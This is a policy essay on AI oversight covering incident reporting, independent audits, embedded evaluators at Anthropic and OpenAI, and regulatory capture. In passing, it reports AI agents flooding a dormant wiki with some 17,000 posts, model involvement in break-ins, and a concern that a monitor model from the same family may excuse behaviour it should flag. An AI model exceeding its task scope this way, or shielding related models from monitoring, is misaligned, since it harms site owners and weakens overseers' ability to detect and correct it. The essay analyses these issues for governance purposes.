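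A faster report is also more likely to be wrong, as Anthropic's change of mind shows. Regulators can therefore require a short first notice and a fuller account later. Anthropic published its first account six days after finding the three incidents, which would have met California's deadline but not New York's or Illinois's. But SB 53 probably didn't require it to report them, since they caused no known death or injury and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing.

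OpenAI faced the same question over a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not made the episode public. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but thousands of posts on a nearly abandoned wiki don't fit clearly into either category.

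OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. A voluntary scheme can include incidents that no law covers, and a company can revise it quickly when its models do something new. But the company also decides which incidents count, even though a report would embarrass it, and no regulator can fine it for missing its own deadline. The state laws carry penalties but cover few incidents.

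*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies seven design choices. These include who must report, whether they can stay anonymous, and whether the system covers near misses as well as harm. The wiki posts were close to a near miss, because the same behaviour on a hospital's website could have done serious damage. Companies have little reason to report near misses to an agency that can punish them. In American aviation, pilots and controllers send such reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. A similar body for AI could learn about more incidents, but a regulator would still be needed to deal with companies that ignore what they learn.

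### What deployers know and developers don't

Most of these duties apply to developers, but deployers often see the harm first. C's recruiters might notice that the tool keeps rejecting good night nurses and start opening those files anyway. C then has a record of every score its staff overruled, and perhaps of complaints from applicants. This workaround protects C's applicants, but it also hides the fault from A and B, the companies that could fix it, because they can't see C's corrections.

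Deployers can also pool their observations to find a fault that none of them could find alone. Suppose the tool should pass 40% of applicants with a career break but passes only 30%. An employer with 10 such applicants would expect four to pass and see three, which could easily be chance. If 400 such employers pooled their counts, they would expect 1,600 passes and see 1,200. That is a shortfall of 400, and chance would normally move the total by only about 30 either way.

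A, B and C could share this information under a contract without revealing anyone's name. Each month, C would send B counts of applicants, passes and overruled scores by group, and B would report to A any pattern that B's own changes don't explain. A would have to reply by a fixed date and warn other customers if the fault was in the model. Small employers would need B to build the counting into the tool, since few of them would do it by hand.

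Developers can set conditions for partners, as Anthropic already does. Since the summer, it has asked organisations that test its unreleased models with weaker safeguards to state the limits of each test, check that the tasks are solvable, and monitor every run. The monitor should stop any run that exceeds those limits and alert a human. But the published conditions don't clearly require the partner to report the incident to Anthropic afterwards, and they don't apply to ordinary customers, who use models with the normal safeguards.

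From December 2027, some of this information will pass from C to B under European law. But the written agreement between A and B is meant to help B comply, so it mainly requires A to give B information. Unless A and B agree otherwise, A may never learn of an ordinary fault that C reports. American law does even less to get a fault like this one reported. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but wrongly rejecting nurses falls far below that threshold.

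Developers have other ways to hear about problems. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one company answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations. It also pays outside researchers who find security flaws. However, a recruiter with a suspicion about night nurses is unlikely to use a scheme meant for security researchers, and the company's answer does not show how many reports come from deployers or what it does with them.

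Companies may also avoid reporting because it creates evidence against them. Once B tells A that the tool may disadvantage women, a rejected applicant's lawyer can ask for the message and argue that both companies knew. Lawmakers could keep the report out of court while leaving the hiring records available. Since 2005, American law has similarly protected hospitals' reports to approved patient safety organisations, but not patients' medical records. Applicants would lose some useful evidence under such a rule, so it makes sense only if companies report and fix faults they would otherwise have kept quiet about.

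## Independent audits and the conditions for trusting them

AI companies hold most of the evidence about how safe their products are, and they have commercial reasons to present it favourably. In an independent audit, an outsider examines that evidence and reports on it. But people use "independent" for very different arrangements. An auditor might own no shares in a model developer and still depend on that developer for next year's fee, access to its models and permission to publish.

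It helps to ask six separate questions about any audit:

- **Who selects the auditor?** A company that chooses its own can avoid the strict ones.
- **Who pays?** An auditor that earns a third of its income from one client has a lot to lose by criticising it.
- **What may the auditor see?** An auditor who sees only the documents a company picks out can't tell what the others contain.
- **Who sets the standard?** A company that writes its own standard can write one it already meets.
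- **Who controls publication?** A company that can cut or delay a report can keep bad news from readers until it no longer matters.
- **What happens to an auditor who is wrong?** If nobody rechecks the work, a careless auditor earns the same fee as a careful one for less effort.

An audit can do well on some of these conditions and badly on others. Paying the auditor from a public fund doesn't help much if the auditor can't see the training records, and full access is of little use to the public if the developer edits the report.

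### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information.

Independent auditors would audit the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one model can still lead to wrong conclusions about its developer. A company's best-known product may be well controlled while an internal model has broader permissions and fewer safeguards. Or the public API may be secure while the model's weights are easy to steal.

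How much an audit can establish depends on how long it lasts and what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels.

| Level | Time and access | Can find | Will probably miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through an API, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in the paperwork | Anything the company conceals, and practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
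| 2, moderate | Months; part of the model's internal workings, logs, decision records, staff interviews | Sloppy work, selectively reported results, policies that staff ignore | Faults outside the sampled areas, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; every model, process and relevant member of staff | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
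| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word for things they can't test. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one it sells. At level 3, they watch major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. At level 4, they assume that the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need level 4 audits to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

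In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best that existing practice had achieved. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 still needed technical research. The cost estimates are loose, but even $5 million a year would be only 0.025% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion. The shortage of people is more serious. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of frontier AI full-time.

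Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. Still, the table plainly shows how much the cheaper kinds of audit miss.

### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator.

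No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for four changes:

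1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fund paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how well their readings matched the colleges' measurements.

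The other plants kept the old system, and the colleges also checked a sample of them near the end, without telling the auditors. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors under the old system had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants improved the most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement in reporting didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

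Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings.

The experiment is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, but its way of checking auditors' work is hard to reproduce fully in AI. In the experiment, a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading. A second AI auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

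Gujarat's other advantage was the number of readings. If an auditor there falsified ten readings and the colleges rechecked 20% at random, they had about an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of the ten. A frontier developer might have only one audit a year, and rechecking 20% of audits at random would miss a false report four times out of five. Someone would have to recheck nearly every audit to match the 89%.

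The Gujarat regulator also acted on what it learned. In the year before the study, its orders cut off electricity or water at least once at about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports would have given plants little reason to clean up if nobody was going to act on them.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of some hiring tools, has had much less effect. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers soon after the law took effect in 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, which the law also requires.

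These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. In the hiring example, hospital group C is covered because its recruiters never open the files of applicants who score below 70. If C told them to weigh the score and the interview equally, it could use the same tool without an audit. An outsider can't see which instruction C gave. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which nobody can tell an employer breaking the law from an exempt one.

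Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. One continuing violation could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 40 find a ratio below the four-fifths threshold. If 4 of those 40 publish, along with 54 of the other 60, then 93% of the published audits will meet the threshold. In the first 13 distinct reports actually published, 96% of the 386 ratios between groups were above 0.8, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

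By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Finding them took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers and auditors also posted each new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

A published audit can understate a gap between groups if it leaves people out. Suppose 160 of 400 men and 136 of 400 women pass, a ratio of 0.85, while another 200 applicants haven't stated their sex. If those 200 are 100 men, of whom 50 pass, and 100 women, of whom 20 pass, the true ratio is 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues show that many of the audited tools could fall below the threshold once missing applicants are counted. Falling below it doesn't violate Local Law 144, which sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though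 it might face a claim under discrimination law.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 published audits in which the city agency had found only one. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the recommendations, which include interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools.

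The law failed mainly because employers could decide they didn't need an audit and because the agency rarely questioned the audits they published, so it would be unfair to put most of the blame on the auditors. The city regulated employers because it has no power over vendors based elsewhere. But it could have required every employer that uses a scoring tool to disclose that, however much weight the employer gives the score.

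### The Illinois audit of 2028

Illinois's law for frontier developers avoids the coverage problem in New York City's law because it applies to developers above fixed thresholds for computing and revenue. A large developer can't escape it by describing its internal decisions differently. From January 2028, each covered developer must have a yearly audit. The table compares this audit with Gujarat's reformed system and New York City's law.

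| | Gujarat after the reform | New York City | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the auditor | Researchers, at random | Employer | Developer |
| Pays | Central fund | Employer | Developer, but the fee can't depend on the result |
| Access | Measurements at the plant | Hiring results, but usually not the vendor's model or training data | Everything "reasonably necessary", under security rules |
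| Standard | Legal limits on pollution | A required calculation with no pass mark | The Act's duties, including following the developer's own framework |
| Publication | Auditor reports to the regulator | Employer posts a summary | Developer posts a summary and a redacted report |
| If the auditor is wrong | Random rechecks and lower pay | No routine recheck | No routine recheck, but the lead auditor signs the report |

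Illinois's rules on selecting and paying auditors are closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. The Act forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor after a year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues note that this incentive remains even when fees don't depend on the result. Finance rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client provides 10–15% of its income. An auditor of frontier developers could easily pass that threshold, because there are so few clients. Latham & Watkins also expect a shortage of qualified auditors, since accountants may lack the technical knowledge and AI researchers may lack auditing experience.

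The Act is strongest on access, because the auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under it. However, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These precautions against theft are reasonable, but an auditor without notes or copies will struggle to defend a disputed finding a year later.

The standard is the weakest part because, as in California, the developer writes its own framework. A could pass by promising to block only 90% of requests for help with biological weapons and keeping that promise. A clean audit would mean only that A did what it said it would do, but many readers would probably take it to mean that the model is safe.

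The auditor may have some room to go further. In the Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers a whole section that also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore question A's claim that a 90% block rate is adequate, though the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and could criticise the safety team's lack of power to delay a release even if A's framework never promised it that power.

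The text tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues find that there are no agreed detailed criteria yet for auditing frontier AI. Until there are, each auditor will have to decide what counts as good evidence, and a developer can compare auditors' criteria before hiring one.

The developer has 30 days to post the report and can remove trade secrets and security information, so what the public sees depends heavily on the developer's restraint. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may not see everything the auditor wrote. They could better judge the redactions if they could read the whole report in confidence.

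The Act's audit provisions set no penalty for a bad audit. The lead auditor's signature helps a little, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that personal signatures have improved financial audits. They also want an official body to inspect AI auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation, like the one Congress created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed.

A yearly audit will also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new model or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and the auditor's conclusions would lapse if the company changed something those conclusions relied on. The Illinois Act requires only the yearly audit, however many models the developer releases in between.

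### California's registry and Virginia's study

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment of AI, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess AI systems and models. The state must begin certifying them by January 2028. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, which must open by January 2029, according to the bill's digest at CalMatters. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that AB 1405 also bars unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits.

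The six questions have less definite answers here because SB 813's framework is voluntary, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law. A developer can decline an assessment. If it wants one, it will presumably choose the verifier, pay the fee and negotiate over access and publication. Certification of verifiers only stops a developer from claiming the state's approval after using an unqualified one.

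California may do better than Illinois on standards, because the state will convene working groups to write them. That removes the developer's power to set its own test, though a lot depends on who joins the groups. The registry could also deter bad audits, if the state is willing to remove the auditors responsible for them.

Illinois requires audits but doesn't vet the auditors, while California vets auditors but leaves audits voluntary. A state that did both would have a better system than either. Virginia might do so, since its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing independent verifiers and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports outside audits, expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

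Licensing mainly addresses whether auditors are competent and penalises bad work, since an auditor can lose the licence. It doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed auditor. To prevent that, the Virginia commission could recommend that the state assign auditors and collect the fees, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It would also have to avoid making the licensing requirements so strict that hardly anyone could qualify.

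### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private bodies a much larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company covered would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, but could choose which one. The regulator would write the detailed rules and check that its clients followed them.

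Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures lack the knowledge to write good technical rules, while self-regulation doesn't make companies answer to the public. In a regulatory market, a private regulator would win clients by inventing a cheaper and more accurate test, so it has more reason to look for one than an ordinary government agency does.

Private regulators could also win clients by being lenient, as auditors did in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by supervising the regulators and withdrawing the licence of any that fails to deliver the required outcomes. That could work well for self-driving cars, because officials could compare the crash rates of each regulator's clients.

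Judging regulators by their clients' safety records would work badly for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's clients together have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 1% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 95% chance. The government would almost certainly be unable to tell them apart, though one group of clients is ten times as dangerous. It could instead judge the regulators on something more frequent, such as near misses or surprise tests of their clients. But it would then need many of the technical experts it lacks, and that lack was a reason for creating a market of regulators.

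SB 813 resembles a regulatory market, except that participation is voluntary. Certified private bodies may compete to offer better assessments, but the companies with the most to hide do not have to buy one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have given outside evaluators access without waiting for a law to require it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that frontier companies take in outsiders and give them access comparable to that of internal risk teams. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

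OpenAI described its own arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It chose METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which specialises in testing models for deception) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Critics had already warned that embedded evaluators would come to identify with the companies hosting them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that Amodei's proposal was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, expects evaluators with a badge and a desk to go to staff drinks, make friends with employees and then find it harder to criticise them.

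The reply is that outsiders without access learn very little. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples withheld from the public, and Anthropic found its fourth break-in only while collecting transcripts for METR. Chiodo's own advice also makes the problem hard to avoid. He says auditors need access to people above all, because an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. Auditors therefore have to rely on the same employees who go to the staff drinks, since those employees are the ones who can explain the documents.

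Rotating evaluators every few months and having colleagues who never visit the company review their conclusions would be better than keeping evaluators out. Rotation won't be enough if evaluators still fear losing access. Gujarat limited how long an auditor could work for the same plant, but auditors kept falsifying reports because plants still chose and paid them.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Both have daily access, but bank examiners work for public authorities, and a bank can't send them away. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, so it could lose the access it needs to write its next report if it writes a harsh one. A law could remove that threat by requiring large developers to admit evaluators and letting a public body choose them.

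Redactions are also disputed. Amodei said that Anthropic couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Suppose an evaluator writes that Anthropic's monitor misses 30% of attacks made through a certain tool. That sentence would help attackers and embarrass the company, so Anthropic could have both honest and dishonest reasons to remove it. An outside arbiter could rule on such cases. At a minimum, evaluators should be free to say whether the redactions hide anything that affects their conclusion.

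Six people also can't examine everything in a large company. Krywko reports Chiodo's view that an audit team can't audit a role in the development team unless one of its own members matches that role. That seems too demanding, since auditors can sample, and a lead auditor can bring in specialists. But six people auditing a large company should state in their report which parts they didn't examine.

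### Personal ties and free computing

Even evaluators who don't socialize with an AI company's staff may already know people there. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

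METR responds that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating those companies' models.

Given the timing, the complaint about that investigation largely fails, unless Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the appointment. But METR now has staff assessing OpenAI from the inside, so what should happen next is still an open question. The simplest precaution would be for the investigator to take no part in METR's work on OpenAI.

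The field's small size explains why auditors have ties to developers, but those ties could still affect their judgement. Banning everyone with a connection would leave too few qualified people. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work on its audit but not lead it. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. Shares are a particular problem for people who move from a private company to an evaluator, because they may be unable to sell quickly.

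An evaluator can also depend on a company without taking its money. METR's investigation of the break-in used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, posted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire level 1 audit. METR couldn't pay salaries with the credits, but it might not have afforded the same analysis without them.

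The credits paid for a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack, which may be the more important problem. If models in a family share blind spots, the one reading the transcripts could classify as acceptable the behaviour it was supposed to report. METR could check for this by having a competitor's model reread a sample of the transcripts. A public fund could cover the cost, which is tiny compared with what developers spend on computing.

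### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a company's staff feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

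The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator important information. Outsiders would need to see the rule and the messages to judge how serious the breach was. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has fired people for similar breaches unrelated to safety.

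OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company, and a developer that couldn't enforce any secrecy rules would probably let fewer evaluators in. But staff who aren't sure what they may say to an evaluator will tend to say less, even if every dismissal was justified, and the evaluator may never find out what it missed.

State law offers these employees limited protection. Illinois will protect certain employees who report serious dangers to its emergency agency or other authorities, but METR is a private organisation, so the law probably won't cover conversations with its staff. The contracts that give evaluators access could add protection by listing the subjects employees may discuss freely, forbidding retaliation for discussing them, and having someone outside the company decide whether an employee disclosed too much.

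## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

Regulators can come to depend on the companies they oversee in many of the same ways that auditors do. Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry's efforts steer regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. People often use the term for any rule that is too weak, or that a large company likes. Scholars have tried to be more precise for over fifty years, but they still disagree about how capture happens and how much evidence an accusation needs.

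### Industries that acquire regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. An industry might want subsidies, fixed prices, restrictions on substitute products, or control over who can enter its market. Stigler thought control over entry was often worth more than a cash subsidy, because new companies would enter the market to share the subsidy. By 1971, the American agency that licensed airlines had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

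An industry can out-lobby a much larger public because its gains are concentrated in a few companies. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people 2 dollars a year and gives five companies 40 million dollars each. Each company has a good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone will study the rule to save 2 dollars.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his theory. In the early 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railways carried freight over shorter distances and trucks could compete with them best. Stigler saw this as a sign of the railways' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that sparsely populated states would have longer rail journeys and could also allow heavy trucks with less danger. They add that the United States removed many controls on airlines and trucking within about a decade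 of Stigler's article, which is hard to explain if those controls existed to protect the industries.

### Regulators between companies and legislators

Stigler made little distinction between legislators and the agencies that work for them. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled an agency that can learn things Congress doesn't know about a company. The company aims to stop the agency from telling Congress what it has learned.

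Laffont and Tirole find that the best response to the threat of capture is to reduce what a firm can gain from it, even though this makes regulation less efficient in other ways. Suppose Congress would require a safeguard if it cost a developer 10 million dollars, but not if it cost 50 million. The agency finds that it costs 10 million. If officials hide the evidence, the developer saves 10 million dollars, so it could offer them favours worth up to that amount, such as well-paid jobs later. Congress could instead require a simpler safeguard, whatever the better one costs. The developer would then gain nothing from hidden evidence, but the public would be less well protected.

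In Laffont and Tirole's model, a group has more power when it benefits from Congress being poorly informed. They point out that influence therefore doesn't simply go to the group willing to pay the most.

An AI regulator may know even less than the agency in this model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls AI a prime example of an industry prone to capture, because the industry changes quickly, its companies know more than their regulators, and its resources are concentrated. If the developer's cost estimate is the only one available, the regulator may serve the developer's interests even though nobody has offered its officials anything.

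### Cultural capture

Officials can also favour an industry because they have come to think like the people in it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) calls this cultural capture and explains that officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. These influences don't have to be rational. In one experiment, people offered more money in a bargaining game to players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the researchers had in effect assigned the label at random.

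Kwak applies the idea to American bank regulators, who loosened many rules before the financial crisis that began in 2007. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials could easily end up negotiating with former colleagues. In 2010, a bank regulator visiting a large financial company told an executive, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the regulator for someone from the new consumer protection agency.

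Such stories are suggestive, but Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. The regulators had plausible arguments that deregulation would make credit cheaper, and they may simply have believed them. A bad result also doesn't prove that a policy was a bad choice at the time.

### Three conditions for a finding of capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars and journalists diagnose capture too easily. One much-quoted piece of evidence for capture is an 1892 letter in which a lawyer advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new railway commission, because the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows what one lawyer expected, not what the commission went on to do.

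They would require anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. **An account of the public interest.** It must be specific enough for someone else to argue that it is wrong.
2. **A shift in policy.** The policy must have moved away from that public interest and towards the industry's interest.
3. **Action and intent by the industry.** The industry must have sought the shift, and its efforts must plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it.

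Their definition also requires the shift to be consistent or repeated, so one favourable decision is not enough to show capture. An industry's gain is not enough either, since almost every policy benefits somebody.

Capture can also be partial. Suppose a rule would be worth 100 million dollars a year to the public, but industry pressure reduces its value to 60 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If the pressure made the rule cost the public 20 million dollars a year more than it was worth, that would be strong capture, and the government should abolish or completely replace the rule. Stigler worried mostly about rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. Abolishing the rules would be a poor remedy for corrosive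 capture, since it would give the industry more of what it wanted.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition "exceptionally demanding", mainly because people disagree about the public interest. Carpenter and Moss consider the former airline regulator probably the closest thing to a proven case, but find even the evidence of the industry's role there inconclusive. They accept that their test may miss some real capture but think false accusations are currently more common.

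The requirement of intent is the most debatable part. If officials and executives became friends at university and now think alike, the public may lose just as much as if the industry had planned it. Intent matters much less for deciding whether officials need other sources of advice than for deciding whether to blame a company. Doole, Stephens and Bertram, writing about environmental rules, prefer a broad definition that treats capture as a risk throughout a regulatory system. Their definition is more useful for designing safeguards, which have to be in place before anyone can prove capture, though the stricter test is fairer for judging an accusation against a particular agency.

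### Five reasons for the same decision

Suppose a regulator plans to require developers' safeguards to block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. After meeting with company A, the model developer in the hiring example, the regulator lowers the requirement to 90%. Whether this is capture depends on why the regulator lowered it.

| Why the regulator chose 90% | Is it capture? |
|---|---|
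| A lobbied for 90%, and the regulator accepted its arguments after hearing from A's critics | Not on this evidence. Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision, and the arguments may have been good |
| A supplied expertise, showing that a 99% filter would also block most vaccine research, and the regulator confirmed it | No, if the public is better off with the research |
| The regulator's staff had recommended 90% before they heard from A | No. They honestly agreed with A, which didn't cause the change |
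| The regulator has two engineers, who had no time to check A's figures | No, unless A helped to keep the regulator short of staff or knowingly gave it false figures |
| A hid evidence that 99% was practical and pressed officials who hoped to work for it, as it had done over earlier rules | Probably |

An outsider who sees only the change from 99% to 90% can't tell these cases apart. Dated drafts, records of meetings, A's internal test results and the history of the regulator's budget would help. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists an underfunded agency as a possible result of capture. Legislators may have refused the money because the industry asked them to, or to save taxes.

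### When the only test belongs to a company

Suppose A has the only test for dangerous biological knowledge, and the regulator makes it the official one. A gains because it already knows how its models score. But if the test catches some dangerous models that would otherwise go unnoticed, the public gains too, so the second condition isn't met.

The same arrangement could become capture later. Suppose a university publishes a test that catches twice as many dangerous models, and A persuades the regulator to ignore it without a good reason. The public is then less well protected than it could be. How the regulator acts once it has an alternative is therefore better evidence of whether it has been captured than its first choice of test. It also matters whether A offered the best test it had or hid a flaw it knew about.

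Kwak describes a similar case in finance. The Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models, which effectively allowed them to borrow more. In return, it gained new powers to oversee the banks, but it left these "essentially unused". This looks worse than adopting A's test, because the commission already had standard rules it could have kept. But it may also have left the powers unused because it had too few staff or misplaced confidence in the banks.

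### Rules that also hurt rivals

A company that asks for regulation may want to burden its competitors. A yearly audit that costs $5 million would hardly matter to a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but it would take 10% of the revenue of a developer with $50 million. The large developer could gain from the requirement even if the audits found no problems.

But useful rules often favour large, established firms too. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) discusses the economist Sam Peltzman's example of American drug regulation. Companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large, established firms can afford much more easily than small ones. Few people would abolish the testing requirement for that reason.

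A company's motive doesn't show whether capture has occurred either. Under the Carpenter and Moss test, a developer that campaigns out of self-interest for a rule that benefits the public has not captured the regulator. Support for regulation is also weak evidence that a company wants to harm rivals, since both companies in Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model profit from safety rules although neither has a competitor.

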